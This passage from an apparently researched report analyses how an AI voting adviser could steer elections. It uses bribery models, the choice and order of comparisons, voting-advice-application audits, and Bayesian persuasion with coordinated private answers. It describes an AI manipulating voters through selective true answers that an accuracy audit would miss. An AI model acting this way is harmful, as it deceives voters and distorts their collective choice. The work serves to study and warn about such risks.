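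In their survey of real ranked-ballot elections, Flanigan and Volić describe ranking a strong rival low as a "non-issue" under instant runoff and a slight weakness of Condorcet methods. But that finding is about tactical voting, and an adviser could also change voters' first choices.

### When the adviser only fills gaps

So far, the adviser has overturned preferences that the voter was sure of. A more cautious adviser would settle only the pairs of candidates that the voter is undecided about. Its power depends on which candidates are possible winners and which are necessary winners. A possible winner wins under at least one way of settling the undecided pairs, while a necessary winner wins under every way. Konczak and Lang introduced both ideas in 2005, and Xia and Conitzer studied them in detail in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*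 (2014).

If every voter asks about all her undecided pairs and accepts every answer, the candidates the adviser could elect are exactly the possible winners. The answers never contradict a firm preference, so the final ballots are one way of settling the undecided pairs, and whoever wins is a possible winner. Conversely, for any possible winner, some set of full rankings elects that candidate and agrees with every voter's firm preferences. The adviser can answer each voter's questions from that voter's ranking in the set, and the voter will end up with that ranking.

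If some voters don't ask the adviser or reject its answers, it may be able to get fewer of the possible winners elected, but it can never get anyone else elected. It also can't keep a necessary winner from winning.

For example, suppose the eleven voters are sure of their first and last choices but undecided about the order of the two in between. Each voter can rank those two in either order, so there are 2,048 possible combinations of rankings.

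| Rule | Whom the adviser could elect |
|---|---|
| Plurality | B only |
| Borda | A or B |
| Copeland | A or B, with C at best in a three-way tie |
| Instant runoff | B or C |

Under plurality, B is a necessary winner because the first places are fixed. Under instant runoff, the one voter with A first and D last decides the outcome by choosing between B and C. Under Copeland's rule, the adviser can get A elected only by persuading all four of C's supporters to put A above B. The adviser has the most room to steer the result under Borda, where it could make A win by 24 points to 20 or B win by 25 to 15.

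A necessary winner would be a strong guarantee, but often there isn't one. Dey (2017) notes in *Manipulative Elicitation* that the concepts of necessary and possible winners are commonly criticized because an election may have no necessary winner and many possible winners. Relying on the guarantee would also require knowing which preferences voters were firm about, and ballots don't record that.

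### Working out who could win

Checking for a necessary winner is easy under Borda and other rules that award points by position. The test compares candidate A with one rival at a time. It settles the undecided pairs on each ballot separately, in the way that is worst for A relative to that rival, then adds up the points. If any rival comes out ahead, A is not a necessary winner. Xia and Conitzer proved that the number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the election.

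Finding a possible winner is harder, because a single set of full rankings has to put the candidate ahead of all her rivals at once. Moving one rival down a ballot moves another up. Moving the candidate above a rival also moves everyone the voter firmly ranks above her ahead of that rival.

Computer scientists call many such problems NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but every known method of finding one can take a time that explodes as the problem grows. Xia and Conitzer's summary for these four rules is as follows, where "hard" means NP-complete or the equivalent for questions about every case:

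| Rule | Is she a possible winner? | Is she a necessary winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy |
| Borda | hard | easy |
| Copeland | hard | hard |
| Instant runoff | hard | hard |

For Borda, the possible-winner question stays hard even if no voter has more than four undecided pairs. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020) describes a general result for a broad family of rules that award points by position. The question is easy only for plurality and veto, and under veto voters in effect vote against their last choice.

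Hardness also depends on what voters are undecided about. A voter might have ranked all the candidates she knows and have no opinion about the rest, which seems a likely reason to consult an adviser. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues, 2020) reports that the question remains hard for Borda in this case. But Xia and Conitzer report that it becomes easy if all voters have ranked the same original candidates and are undecided only about late entrants.

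### Putting a price on each reversed pair

An adviser may be able to overturn some firm preferences but not others. The closest standard model is swap bribery, which Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko introduced in 2009. A briber pays a voter to swap two adjacent candidates in her ranking, at a price that depends on the voter and the pair. The problem is to determine whether the briber can make a chosen candidate win within a budget. For an adviser, the price could represent the effort of persuasion instead of money.

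If every swap counts as one unit, the total for a changed ballot equals its ranking distortion. Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, using the term Kendall tau distance. By this measure, changing the winner outright in the eleven-voter profile takes at least one unit under instant runoff and at least two under the other rules.

The possible-winner question is a special case of swap bribery. In this case, the voters start with any full rankings that fit their firm preferences, swapping an undecided pair is free, and every other swap costs more than the briber's budget. The candidates the briber can make win are then exactly the possible winners. Prices between zero and the budget could describe preferences that are fairly firm but not fixed.

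When prices can vary freely, swap bribery is NP-complete for rules that award points by position, except plurality and veto. With unit prices, it is still hard for Borda. A narrower version, shift bribery, only lets the briber move the favored candidate up a ballot. This resembles an adviser that names its own candidate whenever a voter asks about that candidate. Shift bribery is also hard under Borda, even with unit prices, but it is easy under *k*-approval, where each voter's top *k* candidates get one point each.

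In swap bribery, the briber pays for every reversed pair, but an adviser can reverse many pairs with one answer that the voter accepts. How hard it is for an adviser to change a ranking therefore probably depends more on how many answers the voter must accept, and how surprising they are, than on how many pairs are reversed.

Koutecký and colleagues also study an electorate so large that the briber can change any fraction of each type of voter. This model suits a chatbot, whose answers might persuade 4% of one group and 9% of another. Several computationally hard problems then become easy, including shift bribery and unit-price swap bribery under Borda. Swap bribery with freely varying prices remains hard under Borda, even if the briber can influence only one type of voter.

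### Persuading a group, and backfiring

*How to Change a Group's Collective Decision?* (Hazon, Lin and Kraus, 2013) describes another model, in which a computer program tries to change a group's choice, for example to save energy in a shared office. The program runs the vote, sees all the ballots, and must report the true winner. Before the result is final, it can suggest a new ballot to some of the voters, who can accept or refuse. It may approach only voters who would prefer the new outcome to the old one.

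In their example, nine people choose among four settings by Borda:

- two rank them 3 4 1 2
- two rank them 4 2 1 3
- two rank them 2 3 1 4
- three rank them 1 2 3 4

Option 2, the most wasteful, beats option 1, the most economical, by 16 points to 15. The program asks the first two people to vote 3 1 4 2 instead. If both accept, option 1 wins by 17 to 16. Both people prefer option 1 to option 2, so they get a better result by submitting ballots that don't match their true rankings. The adviser in this report's setting, by contrast, changes what voters believe they prefer.

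Hazon and colleagues proved that finding suitable suggestions is easy for the program under some voting rules, such as plurality and veto, and hard under others, such as Borda. Under *k*-approval, it is easy if the program can approach any number of voters, but hard if that number is limited and *k* is five or more.

Persuasion can backfire if it sways only some of the voters it targets. In *How Hard is Safe Bribery?*, Karia, Mallick and Dey (2022) give an example under plurality in which *a* has 10 votes, *b* has 8 and *c* has 4. A briber who wants *c* to win asks six of *a*'s supporters to vote for *c*. If all six do, *c* wins with 10 votes. If exactly three do, *a* and *c* have 7 each, and *b*, the briber's least favorite, wins with 8. If two or four do, *b* ties for first.

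Hazon and colleagues call a set of suggestions safe if, no matter which voters accept, the result is no worse than before for the program or for anyone who accepts. Under plurality, their program can always avoid backfiring because it never makes suggestions to the current winner's supporters, who have no reason to want a change. The current winner's total therefore can't fall, and no third candidate can win. In the other example, the briber took votes from the leader, which allowed *b* to win.

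Karia and colleagues proved that checking whether a plan is safe is computationally easy for plurality and veto but hard for Borda and Copeland. When the number of candidates is fixed, it is easy for all four rules.

Under instant runoff, a plan can backfire even if everyone follows it. Suppose 17 voters rank three candidates:

- six rank X Y Z
- five rank Z X Y
- four rank Y Z X
- two rank Y X Z

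Z drops out first, and X beats Y by 11 to 6. Now an adviser that favors X convinces the last two voters that X is better than Y, so they vote X Y Z. Y now has only four first places and drops out before Z. Those four ballots pass to Z, who beats X by 9 to 8. The adviser's persuasion has made X lose, and the two voters it convinced get their last choice instead of their second. Under plurality, Borda and Copeland's rule, moving a candidate up a ballot without changing the order of the others can never make her lose.

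### Why hardness is weak protection

In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that every reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. Since no reasonable rule is immune to manipulation, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed in 1989 that computational difficulty might prevent it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes their idea as the claim that manipulation is a real threat only if it is easy to work out how to do it. By that standard, the hardness results for Borda and instant runoff would reassure anyone worried about AI advisers.

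But NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and Faliszewski and Procaccia explain in *AI's War on Manipulation* why typical ones may be much easier. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this for possible winners and found that most cases were easy to solve. They generated 75 Borda elections with 25 candidates and between 10 and 10,000 voters. Quick checks settled 66 of them, each in under 53 seconds. The other nine needed a slower general-purpose solver, and six were still unfinished after 2,000 seconds. The quick checks were always enough on two sets of real preferences, about travel and desserts, though neither set was political.

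Most elections also have few serious candidates. Xia and Conitzer note that the possible-winner and necessary-winner questions both become computationally easy when the number of candidates is fixed and all votes count equally. *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese, 2025) reaches a similar result when only a range is known for each voter's position on each issue. A chatbot might learn roughly that much from a conversation about taxes or immigration.

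An adviser doesn't need the best plan to change the winner. Under the Borda rule, Faliszewski and Procaccia describe a simple step-by-step method that needs at most one more cooperating voter than the minimum. Hazon and colleagues tested a shortcut for choosing which voters to approach, in simulated elections with 32 voters and eight options. When the votes were random, the shortcut could get as many of the options elected as a search through every possible group of voters, and it ran about 500 times faster. When voters tended to agree, the full search could get up to 1.4 more options elected on average.

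*Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) studied how a candidate could answer the questionnaire of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, to be recommended to more voters. Computing the best possible set of answers was infeasible, but answers optimized on 1% of the voters' data got a candidate recommended to nearly as many voters as answers optimized on all of it. The study did not measure the effect on election results.

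The hardness results assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot. Faliszewski and Procaccia explain that researchers chose this assumption because it favors the manipulator, and a problem that is hard even with that advantage should also be hard in realistic conditions. An adviser would know a good deal about the voters who consult it and much less about everyone else. Its uncertainty about those other voters may protect an election more than the difficulty of the calculation does, though opinion polls reduce that uncertainty.

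The number of ballots an adviser can change matters even more. Faliszewski and Procaccia describe results for many common rules when votes are drawn at random. Manipulators almost never succeed if there are far fewer of them than the square root of the number of voters, which is 1,000 for a million voters. If there are far more, they almost always succeed, and a simple strategy is enough. Real votes aren't random draws, and a candidate with a solid lead is much safer than these results suggest. But in both cases, whether manipulation succeeds depends on the size of the lead and hardly at all on how difficult the manipulation is to calculate.

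### Models of an adviser

No published model seems to include both an AI adviser that answers voters' pairwise queries and a voting rule that picks the winner from the resulting ballots. The closest models each cover part of the problem.

*Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) models a user who questions a data source with its own interests, such as a shopping site that prefers to list products in a certain order. A source can be so biased that no wording of the question changes its answer. For a voter, this would mean that rephrasing her question or explaining what she cares about wouldn't get her a more useful comparison from the adviser. But the model has only one user and no election.

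*Manipulating Elections by Changing Voter Perceptions* (2022) models an election in which voters and candidates have positions on the issues, and each voter ranks the candidates by how close their positions are to her own. An adversary can shift where voters think one candidate stands, up to a fixed distance, to make that candidate win or lose. This is similar to an adviser that gives everyone the same slanted account of a candidate. The model doesn't cover private answers that describe the same candidate as a moderate to one voter and a radical to another.

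Dey's model comes closest to pairwise queries. An organizer decides which of the voters' true comparisons to collect, and a rule called minimax regret chooses a winner from this incomplete information. Without changing any voter's answer, the organizer can make any candidate the sole winner unless that candidate's score on the full ballots is the worst possible.

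## Choosing which pairs a voter compares, and in what order

In the examples so far, the adviser misled voters with false answers. An adviser that gives only true answers can still influence a ballot through the comparisons it suggests. Voters stop asking before they have settled every pair, they judge each candidate partly against the ones they have just seen, and any comparison leaves out some issues.

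### Which pairs come up

Suppose 300 voters all have the true ranking A B C but start out knowing nothing about the candidates. Each asks the adviser to compare one pair, accepts its true answer, and votes by plurality using a ranking picked at random from those that still fit. If the adviser suggests comparing A with B, the answer is A, which leaves A B C, A C B and C A B. On average, A gets 200 votes and C gets 100. If it suggests comparing B with C, the answer is B, which leaves A B C, B A C and B C A. B then gets 200 votes on average and A gets 100, so B wins even though all 300 voters would put A first if they were informed.

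Both questions reduce ranking distortion equally, from an average of 1.5 reversed pairs to 1. An auditor who checked that the answers were accurate and that the advice brought ballots closer to the voters' true rankings would find nothing wrong. Asking about A and C would have reduced distortion the most, to an average of two-thirds of a reversed pair, and would have let A win.

If each voter kept asking until she had settled every pair, her ballot would match her true ranking whichever pair came first. The adviser's choice of pairs matters because she stops early and because some answers settle many more pairs than others, as in the earlier example, where one answer settled nine.

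Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, calculate how far an assistant can steer someone only by choosing the questions. In their model, a user must pick one of *n* items without yet knowing what each is worth to her, and the assistant has its own preferences among the items. The assistant divides the items into groups, and the user learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. The assistant then divides that group, and the process repeats until one item is left. If the assistant knew her values, it could lead her to any item worth at least the overall average to her with a single question, by asking her to choose between that item and all the others. It could never lead her to an item worth less than the average.

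For example, suppose four candidates are worth 10, 6, 2 and 2 points to a voter, for an average of 5. If the adviser offers her the second candidate or "one of the others", she compares 6 points with the others' average of about 4.7 and takes the second, even though she likes the first more. No series of questions could lead her to either of the 2-point candidates, because the average value of the remaining candidates starts at 5 and never falls as she chooses.

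An assistant that doesn't know the voter's values does worse. Any fixed order of proposals can fail almost completely for some users. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, which persuades some customers and puts off others. Choosing at random, with the right probabilities, guarantees the assistant at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what it could have gained with full knowledge, where *n* is the number of items, or a quarter with five items. So a chatbot isn't necessarily neutral just because its suggestions vary from one conversation to the next.

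The assistant gains more if it can leave items out. If the user knows nothing about the hidden items and has no alternative, the assistant's best plan is to show her only its favorite. Hiding items stops helping the assistant if she can tell that they are better on average and will leave to get them, or if she has an alternative whose value the assistant doesn't know. A voter is somewhere between these cases, because her ballot lists every candidate and she can notice that one is missing from the conversation, but a name doesn't tell her what the candidate would be worth to her. She is probably most vulnerable to omissions in races for minor offices, where she has few other sources. The model also assumes that she takes the best group on offer without wondering why the assistant divided the items that way. A warier voter could ask about each candidate by name.

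Search engines have long made similar suggestions by completing people's queries as they type. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) reported a series of randomized experiments in which such suggestions shifted people's voting preferences without their awareness.

### The order in which candidates appear

Order matters if seeing one candidate changes how a voter judges the next. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) models this for approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they approve of and the candidate with the most marks wins. Each voter ranks the candidates and finds those below a cut-off unacceptable. She sees the candidates one at a time, and approves one only if she finds that candidate acceptable and better than everyone she has already approved. She can't take an approval back. The best candidate so far, whom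 later candidates have to beat, is called her anchor.

In one example, two voters prefer *a* to *b*, three prefer *b* to *a*, and all five find both acceptable. If each voter sees her favorite first, she approves only that candidate, and *b* wins by 3 to 2. If everyone sees *a* first, with the same preferences, all five approve *a* and only the three who prefer *b* also approve *b*, so *a* wins by 5 to 3.

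The order can even make a voter's ballot conflict with her ranking. Suppose she ranks *x* above *y* above *z*, finds all three acceptable, and sees them in the order *z*, *x*, *y*. She approves *z* and *x* but not *y*, although she prefers *y* to *z*.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou proved that the only approval-based rules that resist every order are those that pick the same winner regardless of the ballots. Under any other rule, changing one voter's ballot changes the result in some election. They show that you can always choose the two versions of her ballot so that they have a candidate in common, and that one ranking produces both versions under different orders. Switching the order for that one voter therefore changes the result.

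Under approval voting, the order of comparisons still can't change the winner if the leader in first choices is the first choice of more voters than find any single rival acceptable. Otherwise, some order gives a rival at least a tie. For example, if the leader is the first choice of 45 out of 100 voters and 45 voters find one rival acceptable, that rival can at least tie under some order.

To exploit anchoring, a planner who controls the order needs to know something about the voters. Under the paper's definition, the planner can manipulate the election only if, given what the planner knows, some order never does worse than any other and sometimes does better. A planner who knows nothing about the voters can't manipulate approval voting in this sense. But knowing how many voters rank each candidate first, or how many find each one acceptable, can be enough, and opinion polls provide roughly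 that information. For example, if all the voters find *a* acceptable and all but one find each of the others acceptable, showing *a* first to everyone makes *a* the sole winner. The proofs use lopsided cases like this one, so they don't establish how often such knowledge would be enough in practice.

An adviser that aims only to elect *a* can put *a* first in every voter's order without knowing anything about the voters. In this model, which uses approval voting, moving *a* to the front while keeping the others in the same order never loses *a* an approval and never gains a rival one, so it cannot hurt *a*'s chances. (This is a short deduction from the model, not one of the paper's theorems.)

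The result doesn't carry over to the four voting rules described earlier. In the model, a voter always approves her favorite and her ranking never changes, so this kind of anchoring wouldn't affect her ballot if she had to name one candidate or rank them all. To affect that ballot, the order of comparisons would have to change her preferences, and there is some evidence that order can change judgments. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite a 2025 study by Radbruch and Schiprowski, which found that evaluators rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were stronger. They also cite research on California ballot measures, which found that a proposition's framing affected votes on little-known measures but that vigorous campaigning weakened the effect.

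The order of the names can also change the adviser's own answer, as the earlier swap tests showed. In two of the political science studies that Denney and DiGiuseppe replicated, swapping the order of a pair changed the model's choice in 8.5% and 8.8% of cases. Repeating the same question changed the choice only 1.4% of the time, so chance explains few of these changes. The model leaned toward the second option in one study and had almost no overall lean in the other, so a correction worked out on one kind of question may fail on another.

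Larger models seem to have less of this problem. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the position of the correct answer on multiple-choice exams mattered much less for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, the two largest models it tested, than for small ones. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the bias in almost every model. But *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that when models chose from long lists, with 160 options in one test, most picked heavily from the early part. A voter who pastes in a long ballot and asks for the best name may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks about two candidates at a time.

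### Which issues the comparison covers

One candidate may be closer to a voter on taxes and another on housing, so a truthful comparison can favor either, depending on which issues it covers. The best evidence on how much the choice of issues matters comes from voting advice applications, because researchers can change their formulas and rerun them. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* did this for Smartvote with data from the 2019 and 2023 Swiss elections. The 2023 data cover 75 questions, 485,838 voters and 4,983 candidates.

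The study looked at how often a party or candidate appeared among a voter's top recommendations, counting as many places as her canton has seats. It describes 11 ways to raise that frequency and estimates the largest gain from eight of them:

| Change | Who could make it | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fielding more candidates | party | 345% |
| Using only the most favorable questions | question designer | 261% |
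| Tailoring one candidate's answers to the voters | candidate | 259% |
| Softening candidates' answers | party or candidate | 248% |
| Breaking ties alphabetically | operator | 210% |
| Changing the matching formula | operator | 105% |
| Changing how much "important" questions count | operator | about 15% |
| Reordering the questions | operator | 6% |

A gain of 261% would take a party from 5% of the top recommendations to 18%. These are best cases, and most parties would gain less. In the canton of St. Gallen, for example, the Green Party could gain 120% if Smartvote used only the 12 questions that suited it best. In that test, nobody's answers changed and every match was correct for the questions included.

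Softening means changing "yes" to "rather yes" and "no" to "rather no". It helps candidates because Smartvote squares the gap between a voter's answer and a candidate's, so large gaps count heavily. Suppose a voter always answers "yes" (100 points) or "no" (0). A candidate with equally strong answers has a squared gap of 0 when they agree and 10,000 when they disagree. With softened answers, at 75 and 25, the squared gaps are 625 and 5,625. Softening therefore adds 625 for each agreement and removes 4,375, seven times as much, for each disagreement, so it helps unless the two agree on more than seven questions in eight. If the formula added up plain gaps, as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat does, softening would help only if they agreed on less than half. In the Swiss data, switching to plain gaps cut the average gain from softening from 207% to 46%.

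Two 2026 audits of Danish tools, both called *Kandidattest* ("candidate test"), also found that small design choices matter. In *It Takes So Little to Change So Much*, Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026) studied the version run by the newspaper Politiken, which asks 20 questions. They generated users who answered at random and compared the recommendations before and after each design change. Dropping one question changed which parties came top for 21.6% of users on average. If the user had marked the dropped question as important, the top candidates changed more than half the time.

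In the audit, adding one point to a single number in the tool's table of weights also changed the top candidates for up to 27% of users. Some of this effect has little to do with politics. Adding one point to every number changed the top candidates for 22% of users, although it raises every candidate's total by the same 20 points and so can't change their order. Those changes must come from rounding. The tool converts totals to whole percentages, which creates and breaks ties for first place, and the audit counted any change in a tie as a changed outcome.

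Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Distances*, audited the version that the news outlet Altinget and the public broadcaster DR ran for the 2026 general election. That version has 29 questions and treats the distance from "strongly agree" to "agree" as equal to the distance from "agree" to a hidden neutral point, though nothing about the words justifies equal distances.

Suppose a voter answers "agree" to three questions. One candidate strongly agrees with all three and is three steps away in total. Another agrees with two and disagrees with the third, and is two steps away in total. The tool therefore ranks the second candidate first, even though that candidate opposes the voter on one issue. If "strongly agree" were only half a step from "agree", the first candidate would be one and a half steps away and would rank first.

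When Knudsen and colleagues doubled the outer step, the top candidates changed for 37.7% of simulated voters and the top parties for 21.9%. Small outer steps favored candidates with strong positions, and large ones favored moderates. Altinget keeps no voter data, so the researchers simulated voters by randomly changing some of real candidates' answers. This is more realistic than generating every answer at random, but real voters' views may be less consistent than candidates' views.

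Both audits include estimates of the effect on election results. Astante and colleagues estimate that dropping one question could have affected about 217,000 votes in the 2022 election, worth 10 to 12 seats. Knudsen and colleagues estimate an effect on 4 to 13 of the 175 seats elected in Denmark, depending on the step size. Both estimates use a survey in which 62% of voters had used a voting advice application and about 45% of those said they followed its advice. They assume that all these people used the tool in question, or one that behaves the same way, and that every changed recommendation changes a vote. They also count voters who move in opposite directions, whose votes would partly cancel out. Knudsen and colleagues call their figures loose upper bounds.

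These percentages probably don't apply directly to a conversation with a chatbot. Danish voters in 2026 had up to 132 candidates to choose from, so many candidates were nearly tied for first place and a small change could reorder them. The result of comparing two named candidates should change less often, unless the two are close. A voter talking to a chatbot can also raise the issues she cares about most, which a fixed questionnaire may leave out.

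Other differences could make a chatbot's influence greater. A conversation may cover only three or four issues, while Astante and colleagues recommend at least 25 questions. Reordering Smartvote's questions made little difference because most people kept going, with about 96% answering the first question and 87% the last. If a voter stops after three issues, the order determines which issues count at all, so the 6% gain from reordering is probably a poor guide to a chatbot's influence. A chatbot can also choose the next issue after learning what the voter thinks about the last one, whereas a questionnaire's designers must choose the questions before any voter answers.

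### When the choice of questions is harmless

Some methods choose their questions selectively and still can't favor any candidate. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies algorithms that find an election's winner without collecting full rankings. The algorithms ask one voter at a time for her next favorite candidate, beginning with her first choice. They use the answers so far to decide which voter to ask next, and stop only when no remaining answers could change the result.

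In the eleven-voter profile, nine answers could be enough under plurality. Once five voters have named B, two have named A and two have named C, no rival can get more than four first places, even if both remaining voters name the same one. An algorithm that doesn't know whom to ask may need more answers. Shah and Yu compare the number of questions such an algorithm asks with the smallest number that could have settled the same election if it had known whom to ask. Under plurality, asking everyone for a first choice requires at most twice that minimum number of questions, and no algorithm can guarantee a better ratio.

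Under Borda, the paper's best guarantee for the ratio of questions asked to the minimum needed grows with the square root of the number of candidates. For every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of candidates. One of the paper's algorithms asks for everyone's first choice, then second, and so on, but stops questioning a voter once she has ranked every candidate who could still win. Real elections are much easier than the worst case, and on more than 7,000 real sets of rankings this algorithm typically needed about twice the minimum number of questions.

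The algorithm therefore always returns a necessary winner, who would also win on the full ballots. Two such algorithms would return the same winner even if they used entirely different questions.

This guarantee fails if the questions stop too soon, which is how the organizer in Dey's model could elect almost any candidate using only true comparisons. The 300 voters who each asked one question were in a similar position to the voters in that model.

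The guarantee also fails if voters are still making up their minds, because it assumes that each voter has a settled ranking and would give the same answer whenever she was asked. If she prefers whichever of *a* and *b* she hears about first, she has no single ranking to uncover. The sequence of questions then helps to shape her ballot, and an algorithm can find the correct winner only for the ballots it helped to shape. People who ask an AI to compare candidates are often in this position, at least for the pairs they ask about. Their views on issues such as rent or immigration may be firmer, but an adviser that asks about those can still influence the ballot through which issues it covers before the voter stops.

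## Steering with true but selective answers

The analysis so far assumes that voters take the adviser's answers at face value. A more careful voter might know that the adviser favors one candidate and discount what it tells her. Selective answers can still steer her, and a branch of economics called Bayesian persuasion gives a way to calculate how far.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) explain the idea with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that chance reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points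 to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The model has two assumptions. The sender (the prosecutor) commits to a policy for what to reveal and can't then hide or alter the result. The receiver (the judge) knows the policy and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, based on how likely the result would be if the defendant were guilty and how likely it would be if he were innocent.

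### One answer for everyone

Voters choosing between two candidates, *c* and *d*, now take the judge's place. They all want the better candidate and agree on what "better" means. They initially give *c* a 0.3 chance of being the better one, and each votes for *c* if she comes to put that chance at 0.5 or higher. Without advice, *c* always loses, but if voters learned which candidate was better, *c* would win with probability 0.3.

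An adviser that favors *c* runs one comparison of the candidates and gives everyone the result. It picks a comparison that *c* always wins when *c* is better, and wins with probability *q* when *c* is worse. By Bayes' rule, a voter who hears that *c* came out ahead believes that *c* is better with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7*q* is no more than 0.3, so *q* can be at most 3/7. At that value, *c* wins whenever *c* is better (probability 0.3) and in three-sevenths of the other cases (0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3), so *c* wins with probability 0.6. If the adviser raised *q* any further, voters would stop believing the comparison and *c* would never win.

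The adviser has doubled *c*'s chance of winning, but the voters are no worse off than if they had ignored it. Without the advice, they would elect *d* and be right 70% of the time. With it, they are still right 70% of the time: when *c* is better (probability 0.3), and when *c* is worse and the comparison shows it (probability 0.4). When all voters want the same thing and hear the same answer, the majority chooses what each voter would choose alone, and no voter would follow advice that made her more likely to be wrong.

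### A different answer for each voter

Suppose there are three voters, so *c* needs two votes. The 3/7 limit applies to each voter separately. If the adviser answers publicly, all three voters hear the same answer, so when *c* is worse and the adviser still recommends it, *c* gets one more vote than it needs. An adviser that answers privately can avoid this by recommending *c* to only two voters at a time.

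When *c* is better, the adviser tells all three voters "*c*". When *c* is worse, with probability *r* it tells two randomly chosen voters "*c*" and the third "*d*"; otherwise it tells everyone "*d*". Each voter therefore hears "*c*" with probability 2*r*/3 when *c* is worse. Setting this equal to 3/7 gives *r* = 9/14. A voter who hears "*c*" assigns probability exactly 0.5 to *c* being better, as before, and votes for *c*. So *c* wins with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75.

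No private scheme can do better. When *c* is worse, each voter supports *c* at most 3/7 of the time, so *c* gets at most 9/7 votes on average. Winning requires at least two votes, so *c* wins at most 9/14 of the time.

The same argument works for *n* voters when *c* needs *k* votes, and gives a winning probability of 0.3 + 0.3*n*/*k*.

| Answers | Voters | Votes needed | Chance that *c* wins | Chance that the better candidate wins |
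|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | any number | majority | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Private | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Private | 5 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Private | 11 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Private | very many | just over half | close to 0.90 | close to 0.40 |

Unlike the public answer, private answers leave voters worse off, and the harm increases with the size of the electorate. If voters start with a different belief *p* that is below one-third, the adviser can raise *c*'s chance from *p* to 2*p* with a public answer, and to nearly 3*p* with private answers in a large electorate. If *p* is one-third or higher, private answers can make *c* almost certain to win.

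These figures come from a short calculation using a published method. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, found the best private policies for several kinds of sender. If each extra supporter is worth more to the sender than the last, the sender should make its recommendations coincide as much as possible. A candidate who needs every vote is in that position. When *k* equals *n*, the formula gives 0.6, the same as for a public answer, so private answers gain nothing under a unanimity rule.

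The example assumes that each voter votes for the candidate she thinks is better and doesn't consider when her vote would be pivotal, meaning that it would decide the result. A voter who did consider this would not be steered by the private answers. If *c* is better, all three voters hear "*c*" and the other two elect *c* without her. Her vote matters only if the other two split, and they split only when *c* is worse. So if she hears "*c*" and cares only about who wins, she should vote for *d*.

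Few voters seem to think this way. Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, note that people know their chance of deciding an election is essentially zero, and that most studies find a large majority of voters aren't strategic. But Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, show that pivotal reasoning wouldn't reliably protect an election anyway. When voters also have some information of their own, as in their model, public answers have no effect in a large election, and neither do private answers that the sender draws independently for each voter. But coordinated private answers can produce any result, at least in one equilibrium (a pattern of voting in which no voter gains by changing her vote).

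The sender usually tells everyone the truth. On rare occasions, it tells almost everyone something uninformative and a few voters the opposite of the truth. A close election is a sign that the rare case has occurred, so voters who consider what a close election would mean conclude the opposite of what they were told. The method still works if a large share of voters don't reason this way.

### The same result with only true statements

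An adviser that tells a voter *c* suits her better when *c* doesn't is lying, but it can get the same figures without saying anything false. Suppose the voters care about housing, transport and taxes, and *c* is ahead on all three when *c* is the better candidate. When *c* is worse, *c* is either behind on all three issues or slightly ahead on two and far behind on the third, which is equally likely to be any of the three.

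| *c*'s position | Probability | Everyone hears about housing | Each voter hears about a different issue | Everyone hears about all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better, ahead on all three | 0.30 | wins | wins 3–0 | wins |
| Worse, ahead on two | 0.45 | wins two times in three | wins 2–1 | loses |
| Worse, ahead on none | 0.25 | loses | loses | loses |
| Chance that *c* wins | | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

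Every answer in this table is true. A voter who hears that *c* is ahead on housing knows that she is hearing about only one of three issues, and she accounts for that correctly. *c* is ahead on housing with probability 0.6 and is the better candidate in half of those cases, so she gives *c* a 0.5 probability of being the better candidate. The result is the same with three million voters instead of three, as long as a third of them hear about each issue.

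The example also shows how a chatbot could coordinate answers across separate conversations. If it decided at random in each conversation whether to say "*c*", about 43% of voters in a large electorate would hear "*c*" when *c* was worse. That isn't a majority, so *c* would win only when *c* was better, which has probability 0.3. An adviser that tells different voters about different issues can instead coordinate its answers through the facts about the candidates, without keeping count of what it has said.

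### When voters want different things

A selective adviser can steer an election more when voters disagree. In *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, Titova (2025) studies a challenger whose position is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. Voters know that the status quo is at 0. Left-wing voters' ideal policy is at −0.2 and right-wing voters' is at 0.4, and the challenger needs the support of both groups to win.

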